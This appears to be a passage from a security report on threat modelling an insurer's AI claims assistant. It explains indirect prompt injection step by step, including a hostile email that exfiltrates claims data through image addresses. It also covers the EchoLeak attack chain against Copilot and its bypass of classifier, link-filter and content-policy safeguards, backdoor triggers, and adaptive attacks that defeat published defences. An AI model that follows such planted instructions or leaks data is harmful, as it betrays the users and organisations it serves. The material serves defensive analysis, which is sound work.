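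They chose three methods. ADMIn has a set list of attacks. The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group. ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram, and takes its threats from outside catalogues including MITRE ATLAS.

After applying all three to the system's AI processes (the paper counts three in one place and four in another), the researchers checked which categories of OWASP's top ten for language models had come up, using the edition before the current one:

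| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | no | no | no |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Improper output handling | no | no | no |
| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
| System prompt leakage | no | no | no |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
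| Misinformation | no | no | no |
| Unbounded consumption | yes | yes | yes |

The two better methods covered four of the nine categories that applied. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three and missed prompt injection, even though the system was built to read email from outsiders.

All three methods missed the supply chain because they have no symbols or catalogue entries for things like third-party machine-learning libraries or packaged software images. A team can't attach a threat to something its diagram can't show. The researchers also left out the parts of the system that don't use AI, which may have contributed.

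Excessive agency is harder to catch because every component can work as intended while the design gives the model too much power or nobody properly checks its output. The three methods mostly cover attacks on the data, the model or the input. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to identify where a flawed output can go, who is responsible for checking it and where people may rely on it too much.

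At the insurer, ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would probably find the email that tricks the assistant into paying a refund (T1), but neither is likely to prompt anyone to ask why an assistant that drafts letters needs to pay refunds. The confident mistake about insurance cover (T5) and the provider's change of model (T9) also fall into categories that all three methods missed.

The table may make the methods look somewhat worse than they are, since the researchers left a category blank whenever the match was unclear. It also covers a single system. A "yes" shows only that the category came up, not whether the threats were serious or how many false ones came with them.

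Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, including effort, and every method scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. One respondent called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which is encouraging, but the team could have learned about it quickly from OWASP's free list, where it ranks first.

The respondents had read a report of the results but hadn't used the methods, so their ratings of effort are guesses. Their requests are probably more informative. They wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to the ticketing system they already use.

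Those requests fit what the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (2025) reports about threat modelling in general. Organisations prefer pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes, and struggle to limit the scope, get documentation, extend the work to many teams and follow up on the results. Poor follow-up can waste even an excellent analysis, because finding a threat doesn't reduce the harm unless someone acts on it.

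### Language models as threat modellers

If people miss so many threats, a company might ask a language model to write the list of threats instead. The model's apparent performance depends heavily on how researchers score its list.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They gave two tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications that had been deliberately built with a combined 70 security flaws. The tools were their own ThreMoLIA, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which has no language model. An expert then judged which of the flaws each tool's threats covered.

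ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in an AI customer support feature, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use it on a claims assistant. ThreMoLIA covered 55 of the other 60 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39, so the AI feature explains only part of the gap.

The 65 comes from ThreMoLIA's best configuration, which merged the results of two prompts on the larger application. Given only that application's diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70, still clearly ahead.

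This is a better test than comparing a list with an expert's opinion, because the flaws exist. But Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. ThreMoLIA uses a language model to remove invented threats, and the researchers treated everything left as valid. Under that scoring, a tool that listed every threat it could would do very well, even though staff at the insurer would have to read the whole list.

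*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results. It compared 56 threat models from six language-model tools with the work of human novices and experts, on two systems that use biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but performance was low, especially on expert-level threats.

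Both results can be right. Deliberately vulnerable applications contain many well-known kinds of flaw, which a language model should be good at recalling, while experts may notice problems specific to one system. Mollaeefar and colleagues also used software to match threats by similarity of meaning, which could miss a good threat that was worded unusually. They found that the choice of model mattered about as much as the prompting, so newer models may well do better than either study suggests.

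*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate tool, built by Amazon Web Services staff, that uses an application's source code to produce attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps. Across seven sample applications, the tool produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models, with human experts reviewing, scored the threats, trees and suggested fixes at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1.

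The tool was weakest at matching attack steps to catalogues of known techniques, and the panel judged only 29% of its matches defensible. A single request to the same language model reached 63% and did as well or better on the quality of individual items, but it covered less, so the tool's main advantage was coverage. These scores don't measure what the tool left out.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents. It trains image-reading models on about 1,200 artificially generated system diagrams and uses a reasoning model to combine their results. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before this training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards.

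Bandara and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy. They show examples and training curves but report no precision, recall or comparison with human analysts. The curves also show signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones. This evidence isn't enough for an insurer to rely on the tool.

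Language models can make mistakes even when sorting known threats into STRIDE's six categories. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested models on threats to 5G phone networks and reported hallucinated content, labels outside the six categories, and labels that contradicted the model's own explanation.

An important threat missing from a plausible list is harder to spot than a wrong label. On the blog Shostack + Friends, Shostack criticises one AI-written threat model as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Part of the complaint is that the threat model starts with assets instead of the four questions, but this is a dispute about method, and Microsoft's advice differs. The worry about non-experts is well founded, though, because they are the most tempted to let a language model do the whole job.

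People working with language models may do better than either alone. *Beyond Automation* (2026) tested this for penetration testing, the authorised attack of a system to find its weaknesses. In 20 matched pairs, participants with a language model made 15.3 findings on average, against 5.6 for those without. But the group without one made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical, and the highest-scoring participant worked without a model.

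The gain may not carry over fully to threat modelling, because a penetration tester can try an attack and see whether it works, which nobody can do with a system that exists only on paper. The insurer could still follow the same pattern with little effort. Its staff should write their own list of threats first, so that a fluent machine-written list doesn't bias their thinking, and then use a language model to look for gaps.

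### Do incidents fall?

None of these studies tracked whether threat modelling reduced incidents once a system was in use. Scandariato and colleagues noted in 2015 that people often credited STRIDE with improving Microsoft's products, but that Microsoft had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness.

The work of their own third-year students offers a hint that the exercise changes what people build. Before using STRIDE, all four teams assumed that some kind of login existed, although the assignment explicitly told them to deal with it. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for the system to prove its identity to customers. But there was no comparison group, and the average team had by then spent about 74 hours on the analysis, so the better requirements may be due to the time spent rather than to STRIDE.

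Some AI studies measure how often attacks succeed before and after a fix. In the *STRIDE-AI* case study, the success rate fell from 80% to 15%. But the test used one small model in a sandbox, and it covered only attacks the testers had already thought of.

Other scores have even less to do with incidents. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) gives a threat model a "completeness" of 0.93, which means that six of the seven system assets were fully represented in one real model, not that 93% of threats were found.

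Public attack benchmarks also have gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) built a classification of attacks on language models from 932 papers and checked six benchmarks against it. None tested any of the 27 kinds of attack that disrupt a service. If the insurer judged its threat model by those benchmarks, it would get no credit for listing the flood of long emails (T6).

A convincing study of whether threat modelling reduces incidents would be hard to run. Companies that model threats are probably more careful in other ways too, so comparing them with companies that don't would be misleading. Researchers would need to randomly choose which of many similar projects use threat modelling, then track them all for years while the underlying AI models kept changing.

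The insurer can at least collect some evidence about its own list during the pilot by recording every incident and near miss, and whether the threat model had included each one. If handlers keep catching errors that are not among the nine threats, the team should reopen the analysis before asking anyone to approve the full system.

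## How can hostile input make the system act against its owner?

Four of the insurer's nine threats begin with something a stranger writes: the email that triggers a refund (T1), the forged sender address (T2), the doctored repair invoice (T4) and the flood of long messages (T6). T1 and T4 are indirect prompt injections because the hostile text reaches the model inside a document and the attacker never uses the assistant directly.

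### Why a stranger's text can steer the model

The model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of tokens. Its training makes it more likely to follow the insurer's instructions but doesn't guarantee it, so a well-written email can still make the model follow the email instead.

David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the application. This case is comparatively easy because a CV should not contain instructions for the model.

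Customer email is harder, because much of it is requests the assistant should handle. A policyholder might ask for a copy of a settlement letter, but the same email from the policyholder's estranged spouse is an attempted theft. Even a careful human clerk couldn't tell the two apart by the wording and would have to check who sent the email.

### How an email can steal a claims file

Suppose a thief wants bank details from the claims files and has only the address of the claims mailbox. The thief writes an ordinary complaint and adds a few sentences asking for the reply to include account details from other claims. Attackers often hide such sentences from people, for instance as white text on a white background. Software that extracts the text for a model usually ignores the colour.

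The assistant reads the mailbox routinely, so the thief can count on it finding the message. An assistant that searches a large archive only when somebody asks a question is harder to reach. Its software typically turns the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fetches the passages whose vectors point in the direction closest to the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when vectors a and b point the same way. The thief's text therefore gets into the context only if it resembles a question that an employee asks.

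The context now holds the insurer's instructions, the email and extracts from the claims files. If the model follows the planted sentences, it searches for more files and copies the account details into its output. The assistant already had permission to read the database, so the thief didn't have to break into it.

The thief still has to get the data out. The assistant can't send email, and a handler who reads the draft would probably notice a stranger's account number, but the model can hide the number in an image's address. Web pages and emails often contain only a picture's address, and the program that displays them fetches the picture from there. The model can write an address that points to the thief's server and ends with the account number. When the handler opens the draft, the program requests the picture, and the thief can read the number in the server's log, while the handler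 sees at most a broken image.

The insurer's diagram doesn't show whether the drafts window loads pictures from the internet. If it does, having a handler check every draft won't prevent this theft, because the data leaves as soon as the handler opens the draft.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security firm Aim Security, built a working data-theft attack of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team did it. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

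The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. Reddy and Gujral explain in a later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), that emailing an employee who occasionally used Copilot was enough.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through. Many genuine business emails ask the reader to gather information, so Ravia considers such messages inherently hard to detect.

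Copilot then had to retrieve the email, and the researchers didn't know what employees would ask or how Copilot's search worked. They wrote one very long email with sections on topics such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. Search software often splits long documents into chunks, so every section had its own chance of matching a question.

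They had also considered a subtler method, adding random characters to a text. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, this could lower the text's cosine similarity to the original to 0.7, which is less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". Ravia expected a language model to understand the garbled text anyway. If so, an attacker could spread copies of one message across an entire search index.

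When an employee's question led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot followed the email's instructions to pick the most sensitive information in the context and put it in a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common link format that puts the address apart from the link text. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers used an image instead, which required no click.

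The last barrier was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft services were. The researchers found a SharePoint service that would fetch content from an outside address, though only after the employee accepted an invitation. Then they found a Teams preview service that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the secret.

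The email also contained an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no clue about the source.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and confirmed that it had affected no customers. According to Ravia, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. A company could have listed prompt injection in its threat model, with the classifier, the link filter and the content policy as controls, and still have been exposed.

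Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production system. That overstates the case, because only researchers are known to have used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) had also described a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The victim had to click that link, so EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click. EchoLeak still worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the malicious email.

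The programmer Simon Willison discussed the attack in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant has the first two, and a drafts window that loads pictures would add the third.

### Copilot again in 2026

Researchers found similar ways through Copilot at least three times in 2026.

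In June, the security firm Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a one-click attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search that could steal emails, confidential files and security codes. According to The Next Web, it combined prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw. One was a race condition, or timing error, in the code that strips dangerous markup. The other was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, much as Aim had done with Teams.

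Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 after judging that it needed no user interaction, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). A company that copies a published score into its risk register should therefore check the assumptions behind that score.

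Varonis followed in August with CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which used malicious links and planted instructions in Copilot's lasting memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. An instruction in memory can remain after the user closes the chat that put it there. Microsoft patched this vulnerability too.

On 3 December, Cato AI Labs, which had disclosed EchoLeak under an earlier name, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open and that Copilot retrieved during a normal request. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). According to the documentation, the sandbox, an isolated area for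 running code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. This is a problem for any customer whose threat model relies on a supplier's documentation.

Microsoft patched the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no victims. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' complaint that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but its three working attacks support it.

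Copilot attracts researchers because it is widely used and holds valuable data, so these findings don't show that it is less safe than its rivals. Other agents have fared no better when researchers tested them. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days in July. The insurer's own assistant will get far less scrutiny than Copilot, and if someone finds a flaw in its software, the insurer will have to write the patch.

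### Is this SQL injection again?

Many security professionals compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for something like a name. David C considers the comparison dangerous, because language models have no equivalent of the parameters that keep a database's commands and data apart. A team that expects a similar fix for prompt injection may buy a product marketed as stopping it, then leave the system with too much power. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do.

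Copilot's record mostly supports this. Microsoft closed EchoLeak's route in 2025, and the same team got through by three other routes the following year. But some of the weak points were in conventional software, such as an incomplete link filter and a leaky sandbox, which Microsoft can properly repair even if it can't make the model ignore every hostile email. The Next Web concludes that prompt injection is making old web vulnerabilities dangerous again, which is a reason to keep fixing them.

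A parameter protects a database because the programmer has fixed the form of the query in advance, and programmers can sometimes restrict a model in the same way. If the assistant only sorted emails into five types of claim, ordinary code could reject any output except the five labels, and a hostile email could at worst get the wrong label. The insurer loses that protection when it lets the model write letters and choose payments.

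In another respect, David C understates the problem. A database never needs to follow instructions entered in a name field, but the claims assistant exists to handle customers' requests. Even a model that could perfectly separate the customer's words from the insurer's would have to decide which requests to grant.

SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies now adding language models to their products are in a worse position than web developers were, because they have no complete fix to adopt.

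### What attackers are doing in the wild

Everything above came from researchers who reported what they found. Two groups searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to see what other people are doing.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The sites' own operators placed 81% of them, and fewer than 2% came from users' comments and posts. Many were meant to keep AI crawlers away, expose bots or improve someone's reputation. In the researchers' tests, models complied in at most 8% of trials.

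Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026 and also found many pranks and attempts to influence AI summaries. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so malicious cases may still be rare. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, all fairly crude, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

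Both searches probably missed the most skilful attacks because they began with known phrases. EchoLeak's email avoided any mention of AI, and public web archives don't include private mailboxes.

Security companies have seen more serious attempts. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages were designed to trigger payments, delete data or leak information. Unit 42 describes the technique as "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed success against a live ad-checking system.

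According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security firm Zscaler documented two campaigns, one a payment scam disguised as software documentation and the other a fake cryptocurrency service. In both, attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security firm, found ten malicious texts aimed at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

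The insurer can therefore assume that some criminals want to make AI agents pay them, and that the method can work. It has no good basis for estimating how many such emails it will get in a year.

### Other ways in

Indirect injection gets most of the attention, but attackers have other routes, and each needs a different kind of access.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Designs most exposed |
|---|---|---|
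| Direct injection by a user | A login or a public chat window | Assistants with wider permissions than the person typing |
| Poisoned document store or memory | A way to get text saved where the system will read it later | Shared drives, ticket systems, customer files, assistants that remember earlier sessions |
| Poisoned training data or model weights | Influence over the training data, or over a model file before the company downloads it | Companies that train models on their own data or run downloaded ones |
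| Malicious tools and packages | Control of a component that the company installs | Coding agents, agents with third-party plug-ins |
| Inputs altered to fool a classifier | A way to submit inputs, preferably many times | Fraud checks, spam filters, image checks |
| Extraction of context or training data | A way to question the system and see its answers | Chatbots with confidential context, models trained on private records |
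| Inputs that exhaust resources | A way to submit inputs, or a web page that the agent visits | Metered models, agents that browse or retry without limits |

Direct injection can come from employees as well as outsiders. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks a company's software update agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

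The person who plants hostile text in a document store or memory needn't be the one who triggers it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that deleting a hostile email doesn't clean a memory the email has already reached. Deleting it also wouldn't remove a copy saved in a claims file.

Someone can also train hidden behaviour into the model itself. Matsuoka describes a system with such a backdoor by a rule with two branches:

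- if T = 1, the system follows the malicious policy, p_mal
- if T = 0, it follows the normal policy, p_benign

The trigger, T, can depend on the conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory, or the agent's tools and permissions. It might be a date, an organisation's name or a combination of two or three ordinary topics, so testers can't try every possibility. They also can't clear a model for use in an agent by testing it in a chat window, because the relevant tools and documents are missing there.

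A backdoored model can do little damage without access. For example, it can't send data anywhere from a machine with no network connection. As Matsuoka notes, a hosted provider doesn't need a sophisticated backdoor to keep its customers' prompts. The provider's handling of requests (T8) is therefore a more immediate concern for the insurer than secret triggers.

Many people in the AI supply chain besides the original developer adapt, merge, compress or package published models for download, and any of them could add a backdoor. The loading code in a model package can also contain ordinary malware. Tools are another risk because their output can contain instructions. The Australian guidance warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a malicious supplier could get an agent to choose its tool by describing it persuasively.

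Matsuoka's review separates laboratory results from real incidents, such as self-spreading software packages and compromised distribution channels. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, it found no public case of the full scenario, in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents and then destroys data.

Such spread is possible in principle where agents message each other. Suppose a company has two groups of agents, and each infected agent infects on average 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in the other. Either group alone would recover, because each infection would cause fewer than one new infection. When the groups are connected, each infection causes 1.1 new ones, so the number of infected agents grows. In Matsuoka's own example the figure is 1.092, and controls on isolation and stored instructions reduce it to 0.381. The insurer has only one agent, but it should redo this part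 of the analysis if it adds more.

Attacks on classifiers are older than language models. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an input x that changes the answer of a classifier f, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to see, which would matter if the insurer started using AI to estimate damage from customers' pictures. EchoLeak's wording evaded a text classifier in a similar way. Unit 42 also found attackers inserting invisible characters between letters and replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look identical.

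Extraction means getting a system to reveal information it holds. This information may be text in the model's context, such as the developer's instructions or another customer's file. Models can also memorise passages from their training data, and an attacker who asks enough questions may recover some of them. The insurer hasn't trained a model on its claims, so its main worry is what the assistant retrieves. That would change if it trained one on old claims letters to improve the drafts.

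Resource attacks can be simple. Google found a site that lured AI agents to a page that never finished loading. Khodayari and colleagues found that 1,018 hosts, about half of those in their combined data, contained instructions to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely. The claims assistant doesn't browse the web, but the same instruction would work just as well in an email, and the insurer would pay for the extra tokens.

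## Which defences against hostile input can a threat model count on?

A security team can make a hostile email less likely to work by choosing a model trained to resist such emails or by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. It can also limit what a successful email achieves, as the €100 cap on refunds does. A threat model should treat these two kinds of defence separately because the evidence for them is very different. A resistant model has an attack success rate measured on particular attacks, which a better attacker can raise. A limit in ordinary code has no such rate, but the code must be correct and cover every route to the harm.

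### Training and filters in 2026

Developers train models on attacks so that the models learn to carry on with the user's task. This training includes an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text in an email or a tool result has no authority to give orders. Training teaches models to follow this ranking but does not guarantee that they will.

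Much of the current data on how well this works comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid it. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

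AI companies now reuse attacks from Gray Swan's contests as a benchmark. The system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 covers 1,130 of them. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a 15-attempt success rate of 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because the two companies ran different tests. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, and Sol did worse against them than in Anthropic's test. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards. The insurer should compare models only within a single test.

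Filters run outside the main model. Anthropic's "probes" inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks the model's actions if they look dangerous. In 129 browser scenarios, auto mode cut the success rate of attacks on the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and on Opus 5 from 3.7% to zero.

Probes alone did less in coding tasks. They cut the rate from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for another model, Mythos 5. None of these results comes from an insurer's mailbox, so the insurer can't copy any of the figures into its threat model.

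The same email could fool both of auto mode's layers, even though they act at different points and Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat them independently. EchoLeak's email read like ordinary business correspondence, and wording like that might get past a probe and also make the resulting action look reasonable to a classifier. A team that multiplies the two layers' failure rates will probably underestimate the chance that an attack gets past both.

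### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public suite of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, and published the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks.

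Both tests used the same model. The 11% success rate applied only to some old attacks, and anyone who took it as a measure of the model's overall vulnerability would have been badly wrong.

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated hostile texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

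Two of the 12 defences are easy enough to add that a supplier may well offer them. Spotlighting uses special marks in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's steps as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's steps as part of the task.

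Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Their models are also old now. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, repeated the exercise at Google DeepMind with current models and a stronger attacker.

In each of the 100 scenarios, an agent does a harmless task, such as booking a tutor, and the attacker has to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a list of the best attempts so far. They get up to 320 tries per scenario.

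Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attack attempts in 87% of scenarios, but resisted all 320 in only 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10% of scenarios, and three models with downloadable weights held out in 1% each. Yet attacks reused from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Weaker Gemini models running the attack never broke Argon within 150 tries. A test result can therefore go out of date as attackers improve, even if the insurer's model never changes.

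Kurakin and colleagues switched off all defences outside the model and chose mostly harmless goals. A model that would refuse to email out a customer database might still call a blood pressure tool, so the figure of a third of scenarios is probably too pessimistic for obviously harmful actions. It may be about right for the insurer's refund tool, since an €80 refund looks as ordinary as a blood pressure reading.

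Real attackers also work under worse conditions than these testers. In the Gray Swan contest, participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack. A fraudster who writes to the claims mailbox sees only a reply, perhaps days later, or a payment.

But a fraudster who guesses which model the insurer rents can probably rent it too, build a rough copy of the assistant, practise on it and send only the best email to the real mailbox. Attacks also carry over between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks which beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. An insurer that picks a cheap, weak model may therefore face attacks developed for a strong one.

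### Comparing models at a single step

A team choosing a model would like to compare candidates without building the whole assistant for each. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) does this with "threat snapshots". A snapshot freezes an agent just before one call to its model. It records everything in the context, where the attacker can insert text, what the attacker wants, and how to score the result from 0 to 1. The researchers can then replay the same moment with a different model.

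The researchers built ten imaginary agents and tested each at three levels of defence, making 30 "snapshots". The levels were a basic prompt, a stricter prompt, and the basic prompt plus a check of the output by the same model. To collect strong attacks, the researchers turned the snapshots into a game, whose 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks. They kept the 210 that worked best across seven models. Each snapshot then faced 21 attacks, five times each, which produced 3,150 scored answers per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average of those scores.

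Across 34 models, reasoning before answering generally improved security, except in the very smallest models. Size by itself made no meaningful difference. Models ranked differently depending on the type of attack, so the insurer should check the results for planted instructions that trigger tools as well as the overall ranking.

The 210 selected attacks scored 0.56 on average, while those released to the public, with the best removed, scored 0.18. If a supplier tests its product with the public attacks, the result will look about three times better just because those attacks are weaker.

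Nobody tuned the benchmark's attacks against the newer models in the list, which is a weakness of all fixed tests. The benchmark also covers one step at a time and doesn't measure how well the models do their ordinary work. The insurer can use it to rule out poor candidates, but not to get a probability for its threat model.

### How a small rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

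P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With Opus 5's single-attempt success rate of 0.2%, the formula gives an attacker a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, 18% in 100 and 86% in 1,000. A fraudster can send 1,000 emails for almost no money.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success and the result of one does not help predict the next. We can check this against published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for Opus 5, from Anthropic's 40-scenario coding test.

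| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% |

The formula is too pessimistic every time, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success after 1,000 attempts, but the true chance can't exceed 50%.

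The insurer has only one assistant and doesn't know which half that assistant is in, which makes this less reassuring. In Anthropic's coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all of them in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Within those 13, about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, three times the published average.

Attackers who learn from earlier tries, by contrast, succeed more often than the assumption of a constant success rate implies. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker had broken Argon in 13% of scenarios after 150 tries and 34% after 320. At a constant rate, it would have reached only 26% after 320 tries. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly luck.

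Learning matters even more after the first success. At a 0.2% success rate, a fraudster needs about 500 emails on average to get one refund of at most €100, which is a poor return. But once one email works, the fraudster can resend it with small changes, and only the ceiling of 50 refunds a day limits the losses. The insurer should therefore treat the first unjustified refund as an emergency, even though the sum is trivial. With medical reports, the first success is enough to cause the harm.

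### Planning before reading

Since any model may eventually follow instructions in a hostile email, some designs keep such emails away from the model that chooses the actions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an early example by Simon Willison, in which a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools.

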